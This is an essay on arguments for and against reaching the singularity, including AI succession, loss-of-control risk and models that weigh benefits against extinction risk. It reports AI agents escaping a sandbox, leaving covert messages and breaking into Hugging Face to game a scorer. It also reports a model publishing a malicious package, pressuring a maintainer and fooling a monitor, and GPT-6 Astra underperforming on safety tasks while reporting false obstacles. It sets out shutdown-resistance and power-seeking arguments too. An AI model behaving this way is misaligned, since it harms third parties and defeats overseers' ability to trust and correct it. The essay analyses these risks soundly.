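The philosopher Derek Shiller gives the most careful version of the argument in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017). He assumes that people will be able to make artificial minds that resemble ours in every way that matters morally, including consciousness, but without human defects such as cruelty, disease and ageing. He starts from the widely accepted principle that we should not benefit ourselves a little if doing so harms future generations far more, for instance by heating the planet.

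That principle raises a puzzle, because large policies change who meets whom and so who is born. The people who live on a hotter planet would not have existed otherwise, so the policy has not made any of them worse off. Shiller argues that if heating the planet is still wrong, it must be because we chose a future with worse lives over one with better lives. In that case, we also have reason to choose the better lives when doing so requires little sacrifice from us. Artificial beings could live much better than humans and use fewer resources, so he concludes that humanity should let itself die out and leave the planet to them. He rules out force and suicide, and imagines each generation having fewer children than the last.

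Shiller considers the objection that medicine could perfect human beings instead. He replies that building good lives from scratch will probably be easier than repairing bodies that did not evolve to be repaired, and that even perfect humans would need a lot of land and food. Another objection is that humans add to the world's diversity. He answers that designers could make artificial beings far more varied than people, and that a small number of humans could remain for diversity's sake.

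Shiller admits that a reader who rejects the conclusion could treat the argument as a refutation of one of its assumptions. The easiest to doubt is the assumption about consciousness, since we may never be able to tell whether artificial minds have it. If they did not, replacing us with them would leave a planet on which nothing was good or bad for anyone. I think the claim that we would lose little is also easy to doubt. Much of what people do, from planting oaks to studying cancer, is worth doing because of the people who will come later. Shiller says that the last humans would have their artificial descendants for company, but this would comfort only those who already regard the machines as descendants.

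Sigal Samuel, who wrote the Vox article, asks to whom the successors would be more valuable. She argues that value is always value to someone, and that people are valuable to themselves. Shiller can answer that the good lives he describes would be good for the artificial beings who lived them. But those beings do not exist yet, and if nobody makes them, nobody has missed anything. The dispute depends on whether failing to create a happy being is a loss. People who think it is not can reject replacement without being prejudiced in favour of their own species.

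Other defenders say that succession will happen anyway. Richard Sutton, a leading researcher in reinforcement learning, argued to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that nobody governs humanity as a whole, that researchers will eventually understand intelligence, that they will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent agents will gain resources and power over time. A treaty against superintelligence depends on governments being able to agree on this one issue without agreeing on how to run the world.

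Inevitable things can be bad, so Sutton needs a separate reason to welcome succession. He ranks it with the formation of stars, planets and life as one of the great stages of the universe, in which designed things take over from things that merely copy themselves. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* objects that arguments of this kind confuse what evolution tends towards with what is good. Sutton also thinks we can choose whether to regard AIs as our offspring. Patel replied that kinship is a weak reason to welcome successors, because the Nazis were human too and nobody would want to hand them the future. Sutton agreed that change should be voluntary, but that condition would be hard to meet because most people would probably refuse.

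A milder version of the case would have people merge with the machines. The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* (2026) reports that Altman wrote in 2017 that humanity could either create digital intelligence and then fade away, or find a way to merge with it. In May 2026 he wrote that OpenAI wants to build tools that elevate people, "not entities to replace them". In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), Torres argues that the merger is replacement under a friendlier name, because uploaded minds would no longer be members of our species. That would be no objection for someone who cares more about memories and projects than about biology. But if only the rich could merge, everyone else would still face the question of replacement.

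*Artificial Intelligence Software Structured to Simulate Human Working Memory* (2022) proposes AI successors to humanity as insurance, because an AI that could maintain and improve itself would preserve human knowledge if a war or plague killed everyone. It would not have to be superintelligent at the start, only capable enough to build its next stage. But people may be unable to stop a machine that can carry on without them, so it could itself cause human extinction.

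*Eigenism* (2026) offers a reason to hope that humans and their successors could live side by side. A powerful AI will one day become obsolete, so it has an interest in a custom of looking after predecessors, including humans. A system that expected to remain the most powerful would not have this reason to keep the custom.

### Doubts about the value of greater intelligence

It is hard to say whether superintelligence would give people anything they could not get from lesser systems. The systems that produced the proofs of autumn 2026 are not superintelligent, and rentosertib came from more modest tools. Much of what people hope for seems achievable with systems that already exist or soon will, though how far narrow systems alone could go is a separate question.

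*What Good is Superintelligent AI?* argues that superintelligence would probably not solve the problems people want it to solve. On this account, intelligence has many dimensions, as the differences between bats, bees and people show, so it is unclear what "more intelligence" promises. A machine that excelled on every dimension might need so much computing power and time that its answer to climate change came too late, while a more limited machine might lack the ability the problem required. A superintelligent machine would also need enough autonomy to find solutions that people had missed, and could use that autonomy to set harmful goals. Above all, poverty and climate change persist because solving them would require many parties to act against their short-term interests. The chapter concludes that it would be foolish to accept known harms now, such as the emissions from data centres, in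 the hope that superintelligence will repair them.

The chapter's doubts about the technology are out of date. It describes AI as good at a limited range of tasks, but within a couple of years AI was settling famous open problems with ordinary amounts of time and computing power. The point about cooperation is stronger, though invention can reduce the need for it. Solar panels fell about 90 per cent in price during the 2010s, and each fall makes it easier for a country to give up coal. Better batteries or cheaper fusion would also help, but no invention would make a government share power or give up its nuclear weapons.

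In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) uses the evolutionary record to question the value of general intelligence. Horseshoe crabs have lasted more than 450 million years without anything like it, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*. When an asteroid ended the age of the dinosaurs, small bodies, varied diets and burrows helped animals survive, but palaeontologists have not identified brainpower as a factor. Larger-brained birds die at lower rates, but larger-brained mammal species run a greater risk of extinction because they breed slowly. In only 300,000 years, humans have acquired several means of destroying themselves. Klotz thinks this danger comes with general intelligence, so even an AI whose goals matched ours would inherit it. He does not call for a ban, but he wants the burden of proof to fall on the people who want to build such systems.

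The comparison is somewhat unfair because it sets a whole lineage, horseshoe crabs, against a single species, *Homo sapiens*. Primates as a group have lasted more than 55 million years. Simple organisms can bring about their own catastrophes too. Cyanobacteria, which Klotz also cites as durable, filled the atmosphere with oxygen, an event that Nielsen likens to a runaway swarm of self-copying machines.

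Klotz thinks the best objection is that only an intelligent species can prevent its own extinction. He replies that none has yet shown that it can, and that intelligence seems to create dangers faster than remedies. NASA took a first step in 2022, when it crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and measurably changed its orbit. That took human intelligence, though, and people created the dangers that worry Klotz most. His argument gives little reason to regret intelligence, since few people would give it up to belong to a species that survives longer, but it does undercut the idea that more intelligence always makes a species safer.

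### Purpose in a solved world

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) asks what people would do if everything went well and machines cured diseases, ended poverty and kept the peace. Losing paid work is the smaller part of the problem, since people could fill their days with leisure. The larger part is that human effort would no longer be necessary for anything. Much leisure also has a practical point that technology could remove. A person who exercises to stay healthy could take a pill instead. Someone who enjoys choosing furniture could let a machine choose, and would like the result better. Even parents might find that a machine could do much of their job better than they could.

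Bostrom replies that a good life can come from things that do not depend on being needed. People could feel great pleasure, and could take it in things that deserve attention, such as beauty or the truths of mathematics. They could do things for their own sake. They could also set themselves goals that only their own effort can meet, as golfers do when they hit the ball towards the hole instead of driving there in a cart and dropping it in by hand. Other people would give them some purposes too. A friend might want a song from you, for example, and not accept a better one from a machine.

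Chess programs now beat every human player, yet people still play and study chess and pay to watch human champions. This is limited evidence, because chess players have always lived in a world where other things depended on them, and nobody knows whether games would be enough if nothing did. Shiller concedes that overcoming limits we impose on ourselves may add less to a life than overcoming limits the world imposes. If so, a solved world would lose something that games could not fully replace. That loss has to be weighed against the 170,000 deaths a day, and many people would accept a less heroic life in order to live longer.

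A society would find it harder than a person to replace what it lost to AI. In *Handing over humanity*, Ruxandra Teslo (2026) describes an employee of a large AI company who expected a benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. He would have preferred a different outcome, but feared the alternative was that everyone would die. Teslo found that many people in San Francisco consider such rule one of the better outcomes, and objects that it leaves people little room to determine their own future. A person whose work is taken over by machines can take up golf, but citizens could not regain self-government by playing at it, because their decisions would count only as long as the machine allowed.

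## The case against reaching the singularity

The main case against reaching the singularity is that superintelligent machines would not do what people want, or even leave them alive. Most of the claimed benefits depend on the machines doing at least one of these. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue this case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they think that losing control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI. They argue that if any company or government built a superintelligence with methods like today's, every person on Earth would die.

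### How people would lose control

The argument runs as follows:

1. Developers can reach superintelligence with roughly the methods they use now. Models have grown more capable as developers added data and chips, and nothing in physics keeps machines below the human level.
2. Developers grow AI and do not design it. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system's output scores well. Nobody writes goals into those numbers, and nobody can yet read the goals off them.
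3. Training therefore cannot guarantee the goals that developers intend. It rewards behaviour, and many different goals produce the same good behaviour until circumstances change.
4. Power is useful for almost any goal. A system with more money, chips and energy can achieve more, and a system that people have switched off achieves nothing.
5. People could not stop a system that was much better than they are at planning, hacking and persuasion. It would also have reason to hide its aims until it was sure of winning.
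6. Nobody would get a second try. Engineers normally learn from accidents, but this one would leave no engineers.

Training can give an AI the wrong goal without anyone noticing. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right. When they moved it, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. It had learned to go right, which in training had earned the same score as going for the coin.

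The claim about power does not depend on malice either. Suppose a system's only goal is to prove as many theorems as possible. More computers would let it prove more, so it has a reason to acquire them. Being switched off would stop it from proving any, so it also has a reason to prevent that. If it were powerful enough, it might cover the land with power stations and data centres, and people would die because it had used what they needed to live.

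### The step that carries the weight

Engineers who want to show that an aircraft or a nuclear plant is safe often write a safety case, which breaks one large claim into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) applied the same method to the book's argument that the system is dangerous. They identified four smaller claims: that superintelligence is reachable with current techniques, that it would not be aligned with human survival, that it would overpower human oversight, and that the first lethal failure would be irreversible.

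The conclusion requires all four claims to be true, so its probability is the product of theirs, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. If each claim is 90 per cent likely, the conclusion is 66 per cent likely, and if each is 70 per cent likely, it is 24 per cent likely. To be 95 per cent sure that everyone would die, a person would have to be almost 99 per cent sure of every claim. The near-certainty of the book's title is therefore hard to justify, but someone with serious doubts about every claim could still reach a roughly one-in-four chance of catastrophe.

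Barrett and colleagues do not rank the four claims, but they note where the evidence can be challenged. They accept that capability has grown with data and computing power, but question whether the trend will continue to superintelligence. The mathematical proofs of autumn 2026 weaken that doubt, though producing them does not amount to superintelligence. For the claim that goals go wrong, they cite experiments such as CoinRun, and note that researchers dispute how far these apply to language models. For the claim that AI would overpower people, they cite an analysis, which has not been peer reviewed, of the cyber, financial and physical means a system might use, and evidence that AI acts faster than institutions can respond.

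The argument depends most on the claim that AI would overpower people, which has the least evidence of the four. If people could beat a misaligned system, it would still be dangerous, but they could switch it off and try again with a better one. The last claim, that the failure would be irreversible, therefore depends on AI overpowering people.

### Evidence from 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Each agent, a copy of a model working on its own task, ran in an isolated environment without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Some may have been impossible. Agents stuck on the unsolved tasks found a way to leave messages for one another, broke out onto the internet and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

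*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what METR and Redwood Research, a group that studies how to keep AI under control, found in the agents' records. About 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July to help one another cheat, and about 700 joined the attack. Most already had the answers, but they had read the paper describing the test and concluded that the automatic scorer would reject answers found by cheating. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the scorer. OpenAI's own scorer did not check for cheating, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

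The incident supports the claim that power is useful for almost any goal. In its first statement on the incident, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused" on a narrow testing goal, and pursuing that goal led them to collect passwords and administrator rights. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks to gather access that might be useful to the group. OpenAI staff had seen some of the unauthorised messages in late May, but the people who handled a security incident in early July did not know what the messages meant.

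The incident does not show that an AI could overpower people. Hugging Face detected the attack and stopped it, and OpenAI began shutting down the remaining test runs on 19 July. The agents also got in one another's way, and some ignored requests from others to pause. They worked hard to fool the scorer, but Greenblatt reports that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. OpenAI had also turned off some safeguards that its released models have. A superintelligence might make none of these mistakes, but the incident cannot confirm that.

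Anthropic disclosed four incidents of its own, which are more informative about what training can fix. Its models were told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet, where they attacked real systems. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used what it obtained from one of them to enter a security company's database. It repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that this was a simulation.

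Anthropic then reran the episode from various points with altered evidence. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly less likely to attack. It stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic had at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but after this analysis it called them misalignment. It identified reasoning biased towards carrying on and recklessness in pursuing a task.

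Anthropic found no coordination between agents in the four cases, no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to evade oversight. Mythos 5 behaved worse in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, where it set up fake accounts to pressure the maintainer of a software project. Later training seems to have helped. When Anthropic recreated the situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time and two newer models about 30 per cent. But the newer models attacked only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so their lower rate might not hold in reality. Anthropic's tests before release had not predicted the problem. One of its new monitors would also have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the monitor accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake.

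A less dramatic finding, published on 4 November, bears more directly on how companies plan to keep superintelligence safe. OpenAI's researchers had noticed that when GPT-6 Astra, the company's newest model at the time, worked on safety research, it abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist. They wrote pairs of coding tasks that differed only in names, comments and documentation, so that one looked like safety research and the other like work on making models more capable. Astra completed about 10 per cent of the graded items in the safety version and 16 per cent in the other. Its predecessor had shown almost no difference between the two versions.

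OpenAI found no evidence of a strategy. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, says that the gap shrank to 0.75 percentage points once the researchers removed every run in which the model's reasoning showed even a brief ethical doubt. The simplest explanation is that Astra was suspicious of tasks such as training a model to evade monitoring, and did them badly when it should have openly refused. Telling it to be careful widened the gap by half.

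Even this innocent explanation supports the claim that training cannot guarantee goals. The gap grew from almost nothing to six points during training, though nobody intended it, and the company's monitors mostly missed it. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (2026) explains that safety research is the worst place for such a fault because a misaligned AI that did this work badly could pass its faults on to its successors. If AI research is accelerating, people would have less time to notice. Soares, quoted there, took the finding as a sign that developers do not understand what happens inside their models and should back off. *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* (Bensinger, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had already told reporters at the launch that progress in intelligence does not guarantee progress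 in alignment.

The best current evidence that AI is safe is that today's models lack the ability to cause a catastrophe, which by definition would not be true of a superintelligence. In August Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" (ITmedia, 2026). METR reviewed that rating in October, and Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) sums up the review as questioning the method but affirming that the risk is low. METR based its conclusion mainly on the models' lack of ability. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

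### How likely experts think it is

People who work on AI have put numbers on the danger, but they have not all estimated the same thing.

| Who | When | Estimate | What they estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | September 2026 | more than 10% | Human extinction within ten years |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | reported October 2026 | about 50% | Human extinction, with no date given |
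| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | September 2026 | 70% | Human extinction within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |
| Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human feedback | November 2026 | "high risk" | An AI takeover within three years |
| Yoshua Bengio, computer scientist | 2023 | 20% | A catastrophic outcome |
| Researchers at leading AI conferences | 2023 | 38% of them said at least 10% | An extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI outperforms people at every task |

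The figures for Hubinger, Irving and Williams come from *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), and the 2023 figures come from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Forbes Australia reported Christiano's remark, which he made at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto.

An AI takeover might not kill everyone, so Christiano's warning is not an estimate of the chance of extinction. The survey's question assumes that AI already outperforms people at everything, so a researcher who thought this would never happen could still have answered 50 per cent. More than half of the researchers answered below 10 per cent. The survey is also more than three years old, and AI has changed a great deal since.

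The estimates cover different periods, so they are easier to compare as yearly rates. If the danger were the same every year, 10 per cent in ten years would be about 1 per cent a year, and 70 per cent in three years would be about 33 per cent a year. Part of that gap comes from Williams's assumption that nobody regulates AI or slows it down. The rest is disagreement between people with inside knowledge of similar systems. The numbers are judgements about an event that has never happened, so nobody has a track record in forecasting it. They do show that fear of extinction is common among the people building the technology, which suggests that the danger is not obviously imaginary.

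### If people keep control

If alignment succeeds and a superintelligence does exactly what its owners intend, they would hold more power than any ruler in history. Even a dictator needs soldiers, police and tax collectors who obey. The August 1991 coup in Moscow failed partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament. An army of machines that carried out every order would remove this check on power, and better alignment would remove it more completely.

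Spreading the technology widely would prevent one group from monopolising it, but it would also give every group, including the doomsday cult that worried Nielsen, the means to cause a catastrophe. Tighter control would reduce that danger but increase the danger of tyranny. A compromise might work, such as a system run by several governments, each able to veto its use. But no government has had to share anything so valuable, and whoever ran the system day to day would be tempted to get round the vetoes.

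People could also lose control of their own affairs without a coup. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats permanent human disempowerment as a separate outcome from extinction or the collapse of civilisation. Everyone would still be alive, and perhaps comfortable, but people would no longer decide what happened.

After a singularity, governments could stop needing their citizens. A state that relies on people's work, taxes and military service has a reason to keep them fairly content. States that live on oil revenue need their people less, and many of them are autocracies. If machines did the work and generated the state's revenue, every country could become like an oil state. Norway remained a democracy after finding a great deal of oil, but it already had strong democratic institutions. Its example is mainly a reason to strengthen institutions before machines take over the economy.

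The other way is close to Dennett's fear that people would forget how to make the decisions they had handed to machines. A town council might let an AI draft its budget because the AI's budgets are better. If, after twenty years, no councillor knew how to draft one, none could tell whether the AI's budget still served the town. The council could vote to take the job back, but schools would be worse and taxes higher until its members learned how to do it again. Giving up a skill can leave people better off, as most of us are for not growing our own food. But a government can direct farmers only if somebody is able to judge what they do, and with superintelligence there might be nobody who could.

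Systems short of superintelligence could pose both dangers. Barrett and colleagues point out that the book's framing leaves out catastrophes caused by human malice or institutional decay. A ban aimed only at superintelligence would not cover them either. Another objection to the singularity is that the machines themselves might suffer, which depends on whether they could have minds.

### The critics and the answers to them

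Some critics think the argument relies on a confused idea of intelligence. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of building their conclusion into their definition. If "superintelligent" means better than people at everything, then a superintelligence is by definition better at seizing power, and the hard question is whether such a system can exist. And if intelligence has many dimensions and no single scale, as the Stellenbosch chapter on Altman's claims argued, a system might be brilliant at mathematics but very bad at persuading a general to support it.

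Even if intelligence cannot be measured on a single scale, the argument requires only a system that is better than people at the few skills that decide conflicts, such as hacking, planning, earning money and designing weapons. Companies already train AI in some of these skills because customers pay for them. OpenAI's agents broke into a company's systems even though they failed to coordinate properly with one another. The critics still have a point, because a system with uneven abilities might well act against people too early and fail. People would then get the second try that the argument rules out.

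Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* accepts that AI will bring great new capabilities but doubts that superhuman intelligence would give a system enough power to kill everyone. It calls this step the weakest in the argument for doom, and argues that the book it reviews greatly underestimates how easily people could keep control. History gives some support to this view, since the cleverest people have rarely been the most powerful, and gaining power also takes money, allies and weapons.

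Unlike a human genius, however, software can make a million copies of itself. The copies could work all day without tiring, share everything they learn and pay people to do physical work. At first they would depend on people to run the power stations and chip factories, so an AI that killed everyone would also be killing itself. The reply is that a system that planned ahead would wait until robots could do this work, and would be helpful in the meantime. That would give people time, but they could not learn much from the system's good behaviour. I think this is the most important disagreement in the debate, because it concerns the claim with the least evidence on either side.

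Another objection is that capability does not bring a drive to dominate. A calculator, for example, is better than any human at arithmetic but does not want anything. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has long argued that people want to dominate one another because they evolved as social animals, and that machines have no such history.

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends only on a system pursuing goals, not on it having an evolved drive for dominance. OpenAI's agents did not evolve by competing for status, yet they still tried to get administrator rights. LeCun's objection is stronger for systems that do not pursue goals on their own, and it also suggests a way to make agents safer. An agent that stopped after a reasonable effort and readily reported failure would have much less use for power. OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up, even when a task seemed impossible. Companies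 have a commercial reason to keep training agents to persist, because persistence is a selling point.

The hardest objection to answer is that the argument cannot be tested. *Reason* says that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, and that the book offers a chain of thought experiments instead. Clara Collier, who does not dismiss the danger, also finds in her review *More Was Possible* that the book does not fully explain its premises. Barrett and colleagues partly agree. They sort safety decisions by what an evaluator can check. Regulators license new reactors before they are built, but can rely on earlier reactors, tested components and mature theory. Superintelligence has no predecessors and no mature theory, so evaluators cannot check the argument or its conclusion against experience and can only judge the quality of the reasoning.

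Yet the claim that superintelligence would be safe cannot be tested either, and the companies trying to build it need that claim to be true. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) discusses a critic, Fearon, who asks how anyone can define something we cannot yet conceive of. It replies that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. It also quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who compares hoping the danger will never arrive to driving towards a cliff and expecting to run out of petrol first.

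Even an untestable argument needs some evidence, or people could use the same reasoning to forbid anything whose dangers they could imagine. Researchers can test several parts of this one on weaker systems, by measuring whether models seek access they do not need, whether they behave differently when they conclude that nobody is watching, and whether better training makes these faults rarer in each generation. If researchers also learned to read a model's goals from its numbers, and the goals kept matching what developers had intended as models grew more capable, much of the case for doom would fail. The results of 2026 are mixed, because newer Claude models attacked less often but Astra developed a fault that its predecessor did not have. The claim that a superintelligence would win is the only one that nobody can safely test.

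## Weighing the benefits against the risk of extinction

Philosophers and economists convert the hoped-for benefits of superintelligence and the risk that it kills everyone into one unit, usually years of life, so that they can compare them. Their conclusions range from accepting almost any risk to accepting almost none, mainly because some count only people now alive and others also count everyone who might be born later.

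### The break-even risk for people now alive

Let L be the number of years an average living person can expect without superintelligence, M the number they can expect if it goes well, and p the chance that it kills everyone at once. If people go ahead, the average person gets M years with probability 1 − p and nothing otherwise, an expected (1 − p) × M years. That is more than L when

p < 1 − L/M

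Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, sets L, the average person's remaining years without superintelligence, at 40, roughly the gap between the world's life expectancy at birth (73) and its median age (a little over 30). For M, the remaining years if superintelligence goes well, he supposes that it would bring medicine good enough to hold everyone's yearly risk of dying at about 0.07 per cent, the rate for healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries. The average person would then live about another 1,400 years. L/M is about 3 per cent, so going ahead raises life expectancy as long as p, the risk of extinction, is below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, M would be 60 and the break-even risk 33 per cent.

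Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He thinks the usual comparison with Russian roulette is misplaced, because someone who refuses to play roulette is safe, while people who forgo superintelligence will still die of something else.

Hardly anyone would accept a 96 per cent risk of extinction, though. One reason is that most people value their thousandth extra year less than their next one. By the formula, a coin toss that either doubles your remaining years or kills you is a fair bet, but Bostrom points out that few people would take it. He borrows a typical estimate of how fast extra years lose value from health economics. On that estimate, a life 35 times as long is only about 14 times as good, which lowers the break-even risk from 97 to 93 per cent.

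Impatience makes a bigger difference. If people value each year 3 per cent less than the year before, the middle rate in Bostrom's paper, the 1,400 years are worth about as much as 33 years enjoyed now, and the 40 years about as much as 18. The break-even risk then falls to 44 per cent.

Even if humanity survives, the 1,400 years are not guaranteed, since whoever controlled the superintelligence might not share the treatment. If a superintelligence that spared humanity had only a one in ten chance of also stopping ageing, M would be 176 years and the break-even risk 77 per cent.

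Some people would go further and say that about seventy years make a full life and that more would add little. Bostrom replies that old age seems to have little to offer mainly because it now brings illness and loneliness, which the treatment would remove. Even under present conditions, over two-thirds of the hospital patients aged 80 or more in one study would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

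Even 44 per cent is far more than most people would tolerate, and the rest of the gap comes from what the formula leaves out. In the formula, extinction is eight billion separate deaths, but people also want their children, their languages and their unfinished work to outlast them. It also compares building superintelligence now only with never building it, although people could wait until it is safer.

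### How long to wait

The 62 million people who die each year are 0.75 per cent of the world's population. Call this yearly mortality m. Someone who waits a year for a safer launch benefits only if they survive the year and the launch then goes well. If the year's safety work lowers the risk from p to p′, the chance of both is (1 − m) × (1 − p′). Launching at once gives a chance of 1 − p. Waiting is therefore better if the year cuts p by more than about

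m(1 − p)

With m at 0.75 per cent and p at 10 per cent, this is about 0.7 percentage points. A year that lowered the risk from 10 to 9 per cent would be worth waiting for, and a year that lowered it to 9.5 per cent would not. (People also get to live through the year itself, which lowers the bar to about 0.6 points if the prize is 1,400 years.)

Bostrom extends this reasoning to find the best launch date. He assumes that safety work removes a fixed share of the remaining risk every year. If r is the rate of that decline, m₀ is mortality before the launch and m₁ mortality after a successful one, people should wait until the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). He takes m₀ as 1/40 and m₁ as 1/1,400. Putting numbers into his formula gives these waiting times:

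| Risk at the start | Safety work removes 1% of the risk a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | none | none | 1.6 years | 1 year |
| 20% | none | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | none | 9 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

It makes sense to wait longest when safety work is fairly slow, because very fast work is soon finished, and if the work is very slow, waiting achieves little and people die in the meantime.

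These waits are probably too short. A mortality of 1/40 is 2.5 per cent a year, more than three times the share of the world's population that dies each year. Bostrom chose it because it gives an average of 40 remaining years, but most people now alive will die decades from now, not at a steady rate from today. With m₀ at 0.75 per cent, the 8 months in the table become about 11 years. That is too long, because the yearly death rate among people now alive will rise as they age. The right figure lies between the two, which could mean anything from hardly pausing to a moratorium of a decade.

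In a more detailed version, Bostrom separates the time before developers have AGI from the time after. Before, researchers can only study weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Afterwards, they can test the AGI itself and use it to help with the work, so he expects a burst of progress lasting weeks or months, then about a year of fairly fast progress, and then a slowdown. A month's pause is most valuable during the burst. In many of his scenarios the best plan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers reach AGI quickly, even sooner than they otherwise would, and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment.

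This advice would change considerably if ageing could be treated without superintelligence. In Bostrom's example, people become confident that age-related decline will slow by 90 per cent within five years. They might then prefer to wait 50 years for a much safer launch, since most of them would live to see it. He does not estimate how likely such a treatment is, though he thinks it more plausible if AGI is still decades away. Anyone who expects narrow AI to produce such a treatment has a reason to delay superintelligence, even if they care only about people now alive.

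The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent under present circumstances. He is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he is 65. The break-even formula implies that a man of his age should accept an even higher risk than the average person, so it does not match how at least some people think about their own lives. But Bostrom does not claim that his models settle policy. He notes that nobody can simply choose the date, and that a badly run pause could push the work into secret or military programmes. He also warned readers of the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* not to fixate on the numbers, and explained that he had not covered how the choice looks if future people count. In a comment under the same post, apparently his, he adds that he would not argue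 that counting only existing people is the correct view.

### If future people count

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, had already worked out the other case and reached nearly the opposite result. He estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, has about 10^13 stars, and assumed that each could support 10^10 people. If a new generation replaced the last every century, each second of delay in settling the supercluster would lose more than ten trillion potential lives.

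Bostrom nevertheless put reducing the risk of extinction ahead of speed, because a delay loses only a tiny share of what the stars could support, while extinction loses all of it. If the stars stay usable for a billion years, a delay of ten million years loses 1 per cent of the total, the same expected loss as one percentage point of extinction risk. He concluded that cutting the risk by one point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. For people now alive, the same cut is worth a delay of about a year and a half under the delay formula.

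The break-even risk changes just as much even if nobody leaves the Earth. Suppose 125 trillion people will live over the next million years if humanity survives, with or without superintelligence. If we count them equally with the living, the break-even risk of going ahead now instead of never falls from 97 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. Each living person still gains 1,360 years, but together those gains are small compared with the years of life that extinction would prevent.

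Philosophers disagree about whether people who may never exist should count. On the person-affecting view, which counts only people who exist or will exist anyway, a painless end to humanity with the present generation would be no loss in itself. On the total view, which adds up the wellbeing of everyone who ever lives, a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than ten billion people with excellent lives. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. Many people find each of these implications hard to believe.

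A decision about superintelligence does not require settling how much future people matter, because even a small weight on them changes the result. If each future life counts for one hundredth as much as a present one, the 125 trillion future people together still matter nearly nine times as much as the long lives of everyone now alive. A year's delay is then worthwhile if it cuts p by 0.07 points, rather than 0.7. Preferring haste while safety work is making even slow progress requires giving future people almost no weight.

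Delay could harm future people too, since a war or an engineered plague could end humanity in the meantime. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs this danger against that of launching. For future people, m in the delay formula becomes the yearly chance of extinction from other causes. If that were 0.1 per cent and p were 10 per cent, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it cut p by more than 0.09 percentage points. Binder was surprised how easily a risk of a few per cent could be rational for humanity to accept. He also found that people who care only about their own survival should accept larger risks than humanity as a whole should. Better safety techniques might then not reduce the danger, because selfish developers could use them to launch sooner.

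### Wealth, long life and the value of more

Counting only years of life leaves out the possibility that superintelligence will make people rich. The economist Charles Jones includes it in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) and finds that the risk worth taking depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with γ (gamma). At γ = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, so wellbeing has no upper limit. At γ = 2, wellbeing has a ceiling, and each doubling closes half the remaining distance to it. At γ = 3, each doubling closes three-quarters of that distance.

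Jones sets the scale for wellbeing using the value Americans put on their own lives. They value a year of life at about 250,000 dollars, about six times average annual consumption. With γ = 2, this implies that the average American already has six-sevenths of the wellbeing that infinite wealth could give. Such a person could therefore gain little from a singularity compared with what they could lose.

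In his first model, AI raises growth to 10 per cent a year, but each year of use brings a 1 per cent chance of extinction. People should stop using it once they are so rich that another year's growth is not worth the risk. With γ = 1 they should continue for 40 years, until consumption is 55 times as high, and accept a total risk of about one in three. With γ = 2 they should stop after four and a half years and a 4 per cent risk, and with γ = 3 after about two and a half years and a 2 per cent risk.

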